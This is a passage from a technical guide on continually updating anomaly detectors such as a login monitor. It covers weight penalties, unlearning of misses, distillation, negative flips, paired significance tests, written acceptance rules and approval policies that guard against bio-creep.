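This is smallest when θ = (3 + F) / (1 + F). The update moves an important weight, with F = 4, only from 1 to 1.4, but it moves an unimportant one, with F = 0.1, from 1 to about 2.8, which is nearly the best value for the new cases.

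To estimate F, the software measures how steeply the loss on each old case changes with the weight, squares that slope and averages the squares. Squaring before averaging keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling out. But the estimate depends on which cases go into it. Suppose the weight's true F is 4 because it matters a great deal for catching night-time intrusions. If the team estimates F from old cases that include no such intrusions, it might get 0.1. The update would then move the weight to 2.8 and raise the loss on night-time intrusions by about 6.6, compared with 0.3 if the estimate were right.

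The penalty can also be too strong. At F = 4, the loss on the new cases falls only from 2 to 1.28, so the detector may keep making the mistake the team wanted to correct. In the card-payment experiments by Du and colleagues, the original detector had 22 false alarms and 90 misses. Updating it without a penalty gave 162 false alarms and 44 misses, and a moderate penalty gave 95 and 43. A penalty ten times stronger gave 32 and 79, close to the original detector's figures.

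The method has to store the old weights and one importance value for each. For a network of 10 million weights, that is about 80 megabytes, however many cases the network originally learned from. The team can then delete the old cases, but it can't re-estimate the importance values without them.

### Teaching a detector about its misses

Du and colleagues were the first to study how a neural detector trained only on normal data could keep learning from reported misses as well as false alarms. One of their detectors reads a computer's log and assigns a probability to each possible next entry. It raises an alert if the actual next entry has a very low probability. Training lowers the loss −log Pr(x), where Pr(x) is the probability the detector assigns to case x, so normal entries become more probable.

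A false alarm needs only more of the same training. For a miss, training must instead lower the probability assigned to the case, which the researchers called unlearning. Simply reversing the training can ruin the detector, because the loss has no upper limit. The reversed training minimizes the normal cases' total loss minus the missed case's loss. If a change raises the missed case's loss by 50 and the normal cases' total loss by 10, that difference falls by 40, so the change counts as an improvement even though normal cases now look more anomalous. If this continues, the detector flags nearly everything.

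The researchers replaced the reversed loss with

max(0, B − loss)

Once the loss on the missed case reaches the bound B, this expression is zero, and raising the loss further has no benefit. They found that a bound of twice the alert level worked well. On the cluster logs, with only misses corrected, a bound of 10 cut misses from 922 to 8 and raised false alarms from 877 to 2,593. A bound of 15 removed the last eight misses but produced 39,828 false alarms.

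The bound isn't enough by itself because the steps can get larger when the software is raising a loss, whereas in ordinary training they get smaller as the loss approaches its minimum. The researchers therefore cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to about 1% of its original value and stopped as soon as the loss passed the bound. This table shows the effect on the cluster logs at a different alert threshold, again with only misses corrected. The test data contained 553,366 normal sessions and 16,838 abnormal ones.

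| Learning rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 1,268 | 575 |
| 0.0002 | 3,061 | 12 |
| 0.001 (1% of the original) | 3,427 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 449,525 | 2 |
| 0.1 (the original) | 552,654 | 1 |

Correcting only false alarms does the reverse. At the lowest learning rate tested, it cut false alarms from 2,692 to 249 but raised misses from 430 to 1,951. This result is more worrying for the login monitor because its reviewers correct about 1,000 false alarms a day and rarely see a miss.

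To protect earlier learning, Du and colleagues added a penalty on changes to important weights, inspired by elastic weight consolidation. They estimated importance from a memory set containing a random sample of validation data held back during the original training and every case corrected since then. With both parts, the detector finished with 157 false alarms and 32 misses. With only the corrected cases, it had 331 false alarms and 149 misses, and with only the validation data, it had 378 and 732. Penalising changes to all weights equally gave 162 false alarms and 782 misses, because the detector was then too rigid to learn from its misses.

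The penalty also limited false alarms on the normal sessions in the original training data. At one threshold, the original detector flagged 4 of these sessions. The updated detector flagged 37 with the penalty and 3,026 without it.

The main experiments covered three kinds of data. These are the results at the middle of the three thresholds tested for each:

| Data | Anomalies in the test | False alarms, original → updated | Misses, original → updated |
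|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs | 16,838 | 1,268 → 362 | 575 → 151 |
| Yahoo network traffic | 13 | 180 → 111 | 9 → 8 |
| Card payments | 387 | 1 → 27 | 96 → 20 |

These figures are fairer than those from the comparison with retraining because the researchers counted each error before using it for a correction. The gains on the cluster logs are large. On the card payments, the updated detector caught 76 more frauds but raised 26 more false alarms, a trade-off most banks would accept. The Yahoo data has too few anomalies to show much about misses, and the anomalies differed so much that learning from one did little to help detect the next.

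The experiments assume that an expert immediately reports every wrong decision, including every miss, which no security team could do. Before using this method, a team should collect misses from seeded attacks, log searches and late reports, and include them in the same updates.

### Protecting only what is still valid

The penalty used by Du and colleagues treats all the old cases in its memory set as worth remembering. After drift, some of them are out of date, and the penalty then protects the wrong lessons. Han and colleagues designed a method called OWAD to deal with this:

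1. It converts each score to a percentile among the old normal cases, which makes changes easier to detect.
2. It tests whether recent scores follow the same distribution as the old ones.
3. If they don't, it gives each old and new case a value m between 0 and 1. It chooses these values so that the selected cases reproduce the new distribution, with as many old cases and as few new ones as possible. People then label only the selected new cases.
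4. It retrains the detector on the selected normal cases, with a penalty on important weights. Each old case counts towards a weight's importance in proportion to its m.

In the one-weight example, F is 4 if all the old cases are still valid and have an m of 1. If the average m falls to 0.025, F becomes 0.1, and the update can move the weight to 2.8 instead of 1.4.

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on network intrusion records, login records and a supercomputer's logs. The table gives errors on the supercomputer logs after one update, in which each method could use labels for up to 30% of the new cases. The later test used data from two periods afterwards.

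| Method | False alarms at once | Misses at once | False alarms later | Misses later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new cases | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 3,350 | 105 | 7,369 | 26 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

OWAD was the only one of these that reduced both kinds of error in both tests. Its advantage depends on labels being scarce, because some of the other methods overtook it when people labelled nearly all the new cases. Full retraining was slightly better on some of the login data, but needed dozens of times as many labels. Removing OWAD's penalty lowered F1 by only about 2%, which suggests that choosing the right cases helped more than protecting the weights.

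The method chooses the values of m using only scores, so it cannot distinguish an obsolete old case from one that is still normal if both have the same score. A reviewer who knows that an office has closed can easily tell them apart.

The researchers also tried OWAD on the control systems of a Chinese electricity company for 18 weeks. On one device, false alarms rose from 68 in the first week to 3,071 in the ninth, after a system update changed the order in which services started. Updating the detector in week 9 resulted in 98 false alarms in week 18, compared with 3,103 without the detector update. On another device, the same comparison gave 154 with the detector update and 1,678 without it. Nobody knew which real anomalies had occurred, so the trial couldn't show whether the detector still caught them.

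Later work has mostly combined these ideas. Faber and colleagues' survey describes CITADEL, a system for networks of connected devices that decides when to update by comparing new data with its replay buffer. A 2025 method for federated learning, in which several sites train a shared detector without pooling their data, uses both replay and penalties to detect attacks that flood a network with traffic. Faber and colleagues also find that most studies still don't report how much computing updates require, and they call for tests that deliberately contaminate the training data. Han and colleagues left wrong labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD for future work.

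### Copying the old detector's scores

Distillation protects the detector's scores instead of its weights. The team keeps a frozen copy of the old detector and runs both versions on a set of comparison cases during training. It then adds a penalty for disagreement, which in a simple version makes the total loss

ℓ_new + α × average of (new score − old score)²

where α sets how closely the new detector has to follow the old one. The weights can change as much as they like if the scores stay similar. This also makes it possible to move to a network of a different size, which a penalty on individual weights doesn't allow.

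This method requires storing one copy of the old detector and the comparison cases. The comparison cases don't need labels, and a team that has deleted its old data can use new cases instead. But the penalty only controls scores on cases similar to those in the comparison set. If that set contains no night-time intrusions, the new detector can stop flagging them without increasing the penalty.

Distillation also copies the old detector's mistakes. The old monitor gave the accountant's harmless login a score of 0.83. If that login is in the comparison set, one part of the training lowers its score while another pulls it back towards 0.83. The team should exclude corrected cases, similar cases and any old behaviour that is no longer normal from the comparison set. For the monitor's known misses, the team should use the true label as the target, because the old score is wrong.

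Researchers have tried distillation for intrusion detection and product inspection. The survey by Faber and colleagues describes a 2025 intrusion-detection method that selects cases by clustering and distils the old detector at several levels of the network. There is less evidence on how distillation performs with reviewers' verdicts than on how replay or weight penalties do, so a team should compare it with a simple replay buffer before adopting it.

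### Keeping old detectors frozen

A factory that adds a product can build a separate detector for it without retraining the existing ones, then add a router that selects which detector to use for each photograph.

Chae and colleagues' router takes 32 patches from the photograph and measures the distance from each to the nearest stored patch for each product. It picks the product with the smallest average distance. With strong image features, it chose correctly for all 1,725 test photographs of the 15 products and all 2,162 test photographs of the 12 products. It also made no errors on 10,900 images from a mixture of 30 industrial and medical categories. When the researchers used it with a separate neural detector for each product, average AUROC was 0.998 on the 15 products and 0.989 on the 12.

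They also compared frozen detectors with continual training in DNE. On the 12 products that arrived before the last round, continual training at first gave an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.864 for the frozen version, but it lost that gain by the end, falling to 0.861. On the other dataset, continual training started slightly behind and finished at 0.615, against 0.794 for the frozen version.

Storage depends on what the team freezes. Keeping only normal patches for 15 products took 352 megabytes, nearly all of it for the shared network used to describe the patches. Each additional product adds 0.6 megabytes and takes 23 seconds to set up. Each separate neural detector adds about 246 megabytes and takes around 22 minutes to train and register.

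Trimming the stored patches is not worth the space it saves. When the researchers cut each product's store from 196 patches to 13, they saved about 8 megabytes, but a measure of how well the detector located defects fell from 57% to 28%. The router still made no errors and the network's weights hadn't changed, so the drop came from losing the detector's record of normal appearance.

This approach typically fails by sending a case to the wrong detector. A normal cable looks defective when the detector compares it with metal nuts. An older router checked whether the photograph contained all the stored patches, which no single photograph can, and it sent 11% of the images of the 15 products to the wrong store. In one test, another router misdirected only 4 of 2,162 photographs, yet the average score for locating defects fell by 1.55 percentage points.

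A login monitor should route each login by something an intruder can't easily change, such as the account's department in the personnel records. Choosing the detector that scores a case as most normal works for products because most of a defective cable still looks like a cable. For logins, that method would send an intruder's midnight login to the detector for night staff, which scores midnight logins as normal.

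Faber and colleagues found that separate detectors beat replay in 56 of 60 comparisons on network and power-plant data. However, they gave each case to the right detector, which they described as unrealistic when nobody knows which condition applies. Separate detectors also can't share what they learn, which may be why one detector trained on all the real photographs did better than 15 separate ones.

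Frozen detectors don't adapt to drift or to verdicts. Chae and colleagues assumed that the appearance of earlier products never changed, so their results don't cover cases such as a supplier switching to a shinier metal. The factory can then unfreeze the detector for the affected product and retrain it with replay. Any forgetting affects only that product, and the team only has to check that the router still recognises the product.

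## Testing an updated detector against the old one

The login monitor's team compares each new version with a reference version, usually the one in use, which stays fixed while the team tries out candidates. The team looks at every case where the two disagree.

### Building the test data

The team needs four kinds of test case, because an update can do damage in several places at once:

| Test cases | For the login monitor | What they can show |
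|---|---|---|
| Recent cases | Every event from the week after the last training case | How the update copes with current conditions |
| Regression set | Confirmed past intrusions, sorted by type | Whether it still catches what the old version caught |
| Previously corrected errors | Logins like the ones reviewers corrected, such as another accountant's at quarter-end | Whether earlier corrections still hold |
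| Ordinary normal events | Logs from different times of year, including holidays and quarter-ends | New false alarms |

The corrected logins themselves make poor test cases, since the new version may simply have memorised them.

The regression set can't consist only of past alerts, because the old detector caught all of those and no replacement could look better. The team has to add the missed anomalies it has collected, so that they make up roughly the share of anomalies the team believes the old detector misses.

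Comparing false alarm rates takes a large sample of normal events. Ten thousand would contain only about ten false alarms, too few to show a 10% rise. A full week of logs contains about 7,000 false alarms, and running both versions on it takes only computing time. But some of the new version's alerts will have no verdicts. If each version raises 1,080 alerts a day and they share 900, nobody has reviewed the 180 that only the new version raised. Counting all of these as false alarms would penalise the new version for catching any intrusions that the old one missed, so reviewers should check a random sample of them.

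### Keeping test cases out of training

An intruder who tries a stolen password 40 times leaves 40 nearly identical events. If 30 of these go into training and 10 into the test, a good result on those 10 is weak evidence that the detector will catch the next intruder. The team should put each incident entirely in training or entirely in the test, and preferably do the same with all events from the same account.

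The regression set also has to stay out of replay buffers, stores of normal examples, the comparison cases used for distillation, and the data used to set the threshold. The training software can reject any case on a protected list, along with near copies of it. When a type of attack is rare, reserving cases for testing leaves few for training. A team with 30 examples of hijacked sessions that reserves 15 for testing has only 15 left to train on, though seeded attacks can make up some of the shortage.

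Age alone is a bad reason to retire a test case, just as it is a bad reason to delete training data. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that a few families of malicious phone apps dominate for years, and that attackers reuse old samples or modify them slightly. But they think performance on future cases may matter more than keeping old detections where malware quickly becomes obsolete.

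The login monitor's team could retire an intrusion if a second review finds the verdict wrong, or if the attacked system no longer exists. Someone who didn't build the update should make these decisions before anyone runs it, because otherwise the team will be tempted to retire the cases that the new version fails. The team should archive each retired case with the reason for retiring it.

### A paired comparison on 400 intrusions

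Suppose the regression set holds 400 confirmed intrusions. The old version catches 320 of them and the new one 328:

| | New version catches it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 308 | 12 | 320 |
| Old version misses it | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

Recall rises from 80% to 82%. The new version catches 20 intrusions that the old one missed, but it misses 12 that the old one caught. Errors like these 12, on cases that the old detector got right, are called negative flips.

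To see whether the improvement could be luck, the team can use McNemar's exact test. If neither version were really better, each of the 32 changed cases would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test asks how often 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12:

p = 2 × P(X ≤ 12), where X ~ Binomial(32, ½)

This gives p ≈ 0.22, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a fifth of the time. The 368 unchanged cases don't affect p, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this test over one that treats the two recall figures as if they came from separate sets of cases. The latter would give a p of about 0.5 here because it ignores how often the versions agree.

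Very different updates can produce the same net gain of eight. With eight gains and no flips, p is 0.008. With 70 gains and 62 flips, p is about 0.5, and the new monitor would catch a substantially different set of intruders from the old one.

A p-value of 0.22 doesn't show that the two versions are equally good either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 percentage points. That would be good enough for many teams, since an update meant, for example, to reduce false alarms only has to avoid making recall much worse.

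But the total can hide a disaster. Suppose the 400 cases break down like this:

| Type | Cases | Old version catches | New version catches | Gains | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 225 | 186 | 199 | 13 | 0 |
| Stolen passwords | 160 | 120 | 127 | 7 | 0 |
| Hijacked sessions | 15 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The new version's recall on hijacked sessions has dropped from 93% to 13%. It missed 12 sessions that the old version caught and caught none that the old version missed, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The team should reject the new version, regardless of its overall score.

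Someone should check the twelve flips, which would take only an hour at five minutes each. Some may be wrong verdicts that the new version no longer reproduces. The reviewer shouldn't know which version flagged the case.

### What a small test set can rule out

Suppose the new version catches all of 300 independent intrusions that the old one caught. The true loss rate r could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

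(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives an r of about 1%. For other set sizes, 3 divided by the number of cases is a good approximation unless the set is very small. The monitor catches 80 intrusions a day, so a 1% loss would mean nearly 300 more missed intrusions a year, and a perfect score on 300 cases can't exclude it.

With 15 cases, a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 18% on the miss rate. The paired test isn't much help at that size. If the new version misses five of 15 hijacked sessions that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed, the p-value is 0.06. The new version could therefore lose a third of the cases without the loss being significant at the usual 5% level, which makes "no significant loss" a dangerous standard for rare types of attack.

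These limits assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 intrusions came from ten attackers who each used one method throughout, the set is closer to ten independent cases, and the upper limit is about 26%. The limits also apply only to attacks like those in the set.

Showing that an updated detector is better takes more data than most people expect. In a worked example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a new model fixes the old model's errors on 6% of cases and introduces errors on 4%. McNemar's test would detect this improvement only about a quarter of the time with 500 test cases, and close to 80% of the time with 2,000.

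### Where negative flips come from

The term comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They were working at Amazon on image classifiers, and they defined the negative flip rate as

negative flip rate = (cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

The flip rate for the 400 intrusions is 12/400, or 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 12/320, or 3.75%. The rate would look negligible over a full day's million events, however many intrusions the new version lost, so the team should report flips separately for intrusions and normal events.

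Negative flips can occur even when the training data stays the same and the team makes no mistake. Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but only one of the two was right on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. The login monitor's team could measure how many flips come from randomness by retraining the old version on its old data with a new random start. If that alone causes 10 flips, then 12 flips after an update are weak evidence about the effect of the new verdicts.

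Ghiani and colleagues show that forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the rate of gains when the previous version was the best so far. On the 400 intrusions, that is 3% − 5%, or −2%. A standard forgetting measure would therefore record an improvement, even if the new version could no longer detect hijacked sessions.

### Training a detector to avoid negative flips

Yan and colleagues call any training that reduces both errors and negative flips positive-congruent training. Their main method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

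λ × Σ [α + β × 1(old model correct)] × ½‖new output − old output‖²

The expression 1(old model correct) equals 1 if the old model got the training case right and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings, α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from the old model's output is six times as large on a case the old model got right as on one it got wrong.

They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same network design for both models. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published figures, because corrections equal the old error rate plus the negative flip rate minus the new error rate.

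| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flips | Old errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary distillation (β = 0) | 31.1% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips and barely changed the error rate, but it also removed two thirds of the corrections. The new model mostly just disagreed with the old one less often. Nothing was lost in this experiment, because both models were trained on the same photographs and the new one had no additional information.

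The settings also matter. Raising β to 20 increased negative flips to 6.9%, slightly more than with ordinary training.

### The cost of staying close to the old version

The penalty reduces accuracy more when the new model has learned more than the old one. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the new network was larger and had twice as much training data. Ordinary training cut the error rate from 35.3% to 23.8%, with 3.6% negative flips. One version of focal distillation lowered the flips to 2.3%, but its error rate was 28.6%. Compared with ordinary training, it avoided about 1.3 points of new errors but lost about 6.1 points of corrections.

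Like ordinary distillation, focal distillation can undo corrections. The old version was wrong about the accountant's login, so the login doesn't get the extra weight β, but α still pulls its score back up. Setting α to 0 would stop this, but in the ImageNet tests, setting α to 0 and β to 1 left 5.3% negative flips, only a little better than ordinary training.

Ghiani and colleagues measured the trade-off in malware detectors. They divided Android apps into three-month periods and updated each detector one period at a time, comparing three ways of training. Each cell gives recall, followed by the negative flip rate among malicious apps:

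| Test | New data only | New data with focal distillation | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA apps, current and earlier periods | 84.0%, 3.17% | 83.7%, 1.05% | 87.1%, 1.16% |
| TESSERACT apps, current and earlier periods | 84.9%, 2.92% | 81.3%, 1.75% | 92.3%, 0.54% |
| TESSERACT apps, current and later periods | 70.8%, 2.09% | 61.9%, 0.76% | 71.1%, 1.04% |
| ELSA apps, a deeper network | 76.3%, 7.08% | 63.9%, 3.35% | 85.2%, 2.91% |

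Focal distillation reduced negative flips in every row, but recall fell by 9 and 12 points in the last two. A detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose, so a low flip rate alone doesn't show that the detector has improved. Precision improved in every row, which might justify the lower recall for a team with too many false alarms. Training on all the data gave the best recall in every test, and in three of the four it produced about as many negative flips as focal distillation or fewer.

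Averaging several networks avoids copying the old model's mistakes. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain that a network's output for a case depends partly on its random starting weights. Averaging m networks divides the variance of that random part by m, so two averaged models disagree less. *ELODI* also reports that many flips happen far from the decision boundary, so a team that checks only cases near the threshold would miss them.

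Running 16 networks on every login takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues train a single network to imitate the average of several networks with the same architecture. When they replaced a small image network with a larger one, their method produced 29% fewer negative flips than earlier methods, without the loss in accuracy. The method works best if the team also trained the old model this way, which is a reason to start using it before the first update.

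Negative flips are harder to reduce when an update adds new categories. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of image classes from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation reduced negative flips only from 8.1% to 7.1%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes protecting the gap between the scores of old classes and their rivals, but warns that a simple adjustment of this kind can leave the model undertrained on the new classes. A team that has just trained its detector on a new attack should therefore test it on that attack separately.

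### Wrong verdicts and deliberate evasion

Focal distillation uses the recorded labels to decide where the old model was right. If a reviewer deferred to a high score and recorded a harmless login as an intrusion, the old model appears to have been correct, and training gives six times the normal weight to preserving that mistake.

Caciolai, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding*, tested the effect of wrong labels for Amazon's Alexa. With the original labels on a public set of spoken requests, focal distillation cut negative flips by about 30% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. They then mislabelled 20%, 40% or 60% of the requests at random. The method still reduced flips at every level when the model sorted requests into 18 broad subjects, but flips rose by 4%, 23% and 32% respectively when the model sorted them into 60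 specific intents.

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to labelling errors, but their results support this only for the easier task. They tested error rates far above the 2% assumed for the login monitor's reviewers. However, the errors they tested were random. Contaminated labels systematically agree with the old model, so they may be more harmful than the experiment suggests.

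An update can also make a detector easier to fool. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied image classifiers built to withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, such changes fooled it but not the old one on between 2% and 6% of all the test pictures.

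In one update, positive-congruent training lowered ordinary negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the share of pictures that an attacker could get misclassified rose from 41% to 84%, probably because the training used only unaltered pictures. Angioni and colleagues' method also trains on attacked pictures, and it kept that share at 40% with 2.3% negative flips. The login monitor's regression set should likewise include altered copies of known attacks, such as the same intrusion at a different hour or from a machine with a copied name.

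### Using both versions

If the new version is better overall but misjudges some cases the old one got right, the team could send just those cases to the old one, but identifying them is difficult. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in updates to language models, including low confidence and large changes between the two models' outputs. No sign worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

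A simpler option for a monitor is to raise an alert if either version flags the event. This would catch 340 of the 400 intrusions (85%), including every one the old version caught. If each version raises 1,080 alerts a day and they share 900 of them, reviewers would get 1,260 alerts and need 15 more hours a day. The extra work may be worthwhile for a few weeks while the team repairs the new version.

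### A study of updates to a medical model

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examined how retraining affects individual patients. The study used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, drawn from four public American datasets. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week, each lasting at least three hours.

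The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches and kept each patient in a single batch. They compared no retraining with retraining on all past data, on only the latest batch, or on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch. They tested each model on the next batch, as in real use, and on a fixed group of 10% of the patients. The fixed group matters because a change in results from one batch to the next could just mean the new patients are easier or harder to predict.

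These are the average results from their comparison of male and female patients:

| Retraining | AUROC | Gap in recall between the sexes | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| All past data | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Arbitrariness here means how much a patient's prediction depends on which records were in the training sample. The researchers estimated it by retraining on many random resamples and checking how often the resulting models gave the same prediction. Training on all past data gave the most consistent predictions. The random sample gave more consistent predictions than the latest batch, which had about the same amount of data. This suggests that the variety of older records helped, not just their number.

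Between consecutive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. This counts corrections as well as new errors, so it isn't a negative flip rate. Among patients from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The figures were 4.2% for older patients and 1.3% for younger ones. With 496 patients, these percentages represent few people, and the results table gives no margins of error.

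Bilionis and colleagues say that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened the differences between groups. Their own averages don't fully support this, since that strategy had the smallest gap in recall between the sexes. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of patients who had a period of very inconsistent predictions, 31.9% in the text and 9% to 17% in a table. The study's design is more useful than its exact numbers, particularly its use of a moving test alongside a fixed one and its breakdown by group. For the login monitor, a similar breakdown might show that an update has moved most of the false alarms onto the night shift.

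### A written acceptance rule

The team should write down what it will accept before it runs the new version, because almost any result looks tolerable to people who have spent a month on an update. If the login monitor's current version is 4.2, the rule might read:

> Version 4.3 may replace version 4.2 only if it meets five conditions at the threshold planned for release. First, on the regression set, the 95% confidence interval for the change in overall recall must stay above −2 points. Second, no intrusion type with 100 or more cases may lose more than 3 points of recall, and no smaller type may have more than one negative flip, which is an intrusion that version 4.2 caught and version 4.3 misses. A type with fewer than 15 cases counts as untested until the team adds seeded attacks. Third, over a full week of recent logs, version 4.3 may raise at most 5% more alerts than version 4.2,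 and no department's alerts may double. Fourth, version 4.3 may miss at most 5% of the intrusions that version 4.2 caught, and none on the list of attacks that the monitor must always catch. A reviewer must examine every negative flip. Fifth, version 4.3 must get at least as many of the previously corrected kinds of case right as version 4.2 does.

The limits are a matter of judgement. A 5% limit on extra alerts allows 54 more a day, which take four and a half hours to review, and a team with no time to spare would set it at zero. A limit on negative flips also has to account for small losses adding up over repeated approvals.

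The version that lost the hijacked sessions passes the first condition, with an interval starting at −0.8 points. Its negative flip rate of 3.75% is also within the 5% limit. It fails the second condition because all 12 negative flips are in a single type that has 15 cases.

Each condition is a separate limit, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. With a single weighted score, the 20 gains could have offset the 12 losses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the same idea in training by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. That work then relaxed the requirement into a penalty so that a model could train on it.

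An updated detector can pass and still be poorly tested on rare attacks. With one flip in 15 cases, the true loss rate could be as high as 28%, so the team should keep adding seeded hijacked sessions after the release and running both versions on them.

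## Approving, releasing and reversing a series of updates

The acceptance rule for version 4.3 compares it only with version 4.2. If a similar rule let each update lose up to 1 percentage point of recall, ten successive updates that each lost 0.8 points would all pass. Recall would fall from 80% to 72%, and the monitor would miss 28 intrusions a day instead of 20.

If the team had compared each update with the original version, the second update would have broken the limit, because it is 1.6 points below the original. A test on 400 intrusions might miss a gap that small. But the gap from the original grows with every update until it is obvious, while the gap from the previous version stays at 0.8 points, which the test may never detect.

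A fixed reference can also become too low as the detector improves. Once recall has risen to 88%, an update could lose nine points and still be within one point of the original 80%. The team can prevent this by also comparing each update with the best approved version. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) propose another option, a cumulative budget for tolerated losses. With a budget of 2 points, the team would refuse the third update because it would bring the total loss to 2.4 points.

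### Bio-creep

The name for this gradual decline comes from drug trials. Everson-Stewart and Emerson, in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, explain that a trial may accept a new drug that is slightly worse than the current standard. If each later trial compares its new drug with the last one accepted, the trials can eventually accept a drug that doesn't work.

In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied the same problem in diagnostic software. They treat each approval as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the update is unacceptable. In their simulations, an update is acceptable if it is better on sensitivity (recall) or specificity and at most 5 points worse on the other.

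They compared six policies. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped places each time. Any two consecutive updates therefore made both measures worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The results come from the preprint, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019):

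| Policy | What a new model has to match | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Approves no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved model | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved model, with a flexible error limit | 77.7% | 79.9% |

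Testing updates against the last approved model failed when the updates got steadily worse. When they alternated between better and worse, testing against the original model failed because the original was so weak that 43 models passed. Only BAC and BABR did well in both cases.

The bad approval count (BAC) policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to at most 0.2. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model, so slow decline counts as well as sudden drops. The policy tests each new model against the approved ones from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each new model uses up part of the 0.2 allowance, and that part becomes available again when the model's test is more than 15 rounds old. Over 200 rounds, this could still allow two or three bad approvals. Without the 15-round window, the allowance would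 run out and the policy would approve almost nothing.

BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) instead limits a ratio:

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is a model that has proved better than the previous benchmark. Developers who deliver clear improvements are therefore allowed more errors. BABR limits the number of false benchmarks in the same way.

The main drawback of this caution is delay. When developers retrained a model on a growing dataset for 40 rounds, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 92% over the whole run, compared with 84% for Reset and 82.5% for BAC. All three ended above 95%. Requiring evidence at all thus lowered the average by 8 points, and protecting against bio-creep lowered it by only about 1.5 more. When each proposal was a large improvement, the final models under Reset and BABR differed by 4% according to the study's text, but both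 have a final sensitivity of 80.2% in the preprint's table.

These policies do not protect against rapid drift. When the ranking of the models kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model would have had 77%. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is stable before using these policies. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

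The journal published two responses, one by Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and one by Rose (2021). Both describe difficulties that arise in real use. In *Rejoinder to Discussions on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon agreed that their work needs substantial extensions before anyone can know whether such policies are safe in practice.

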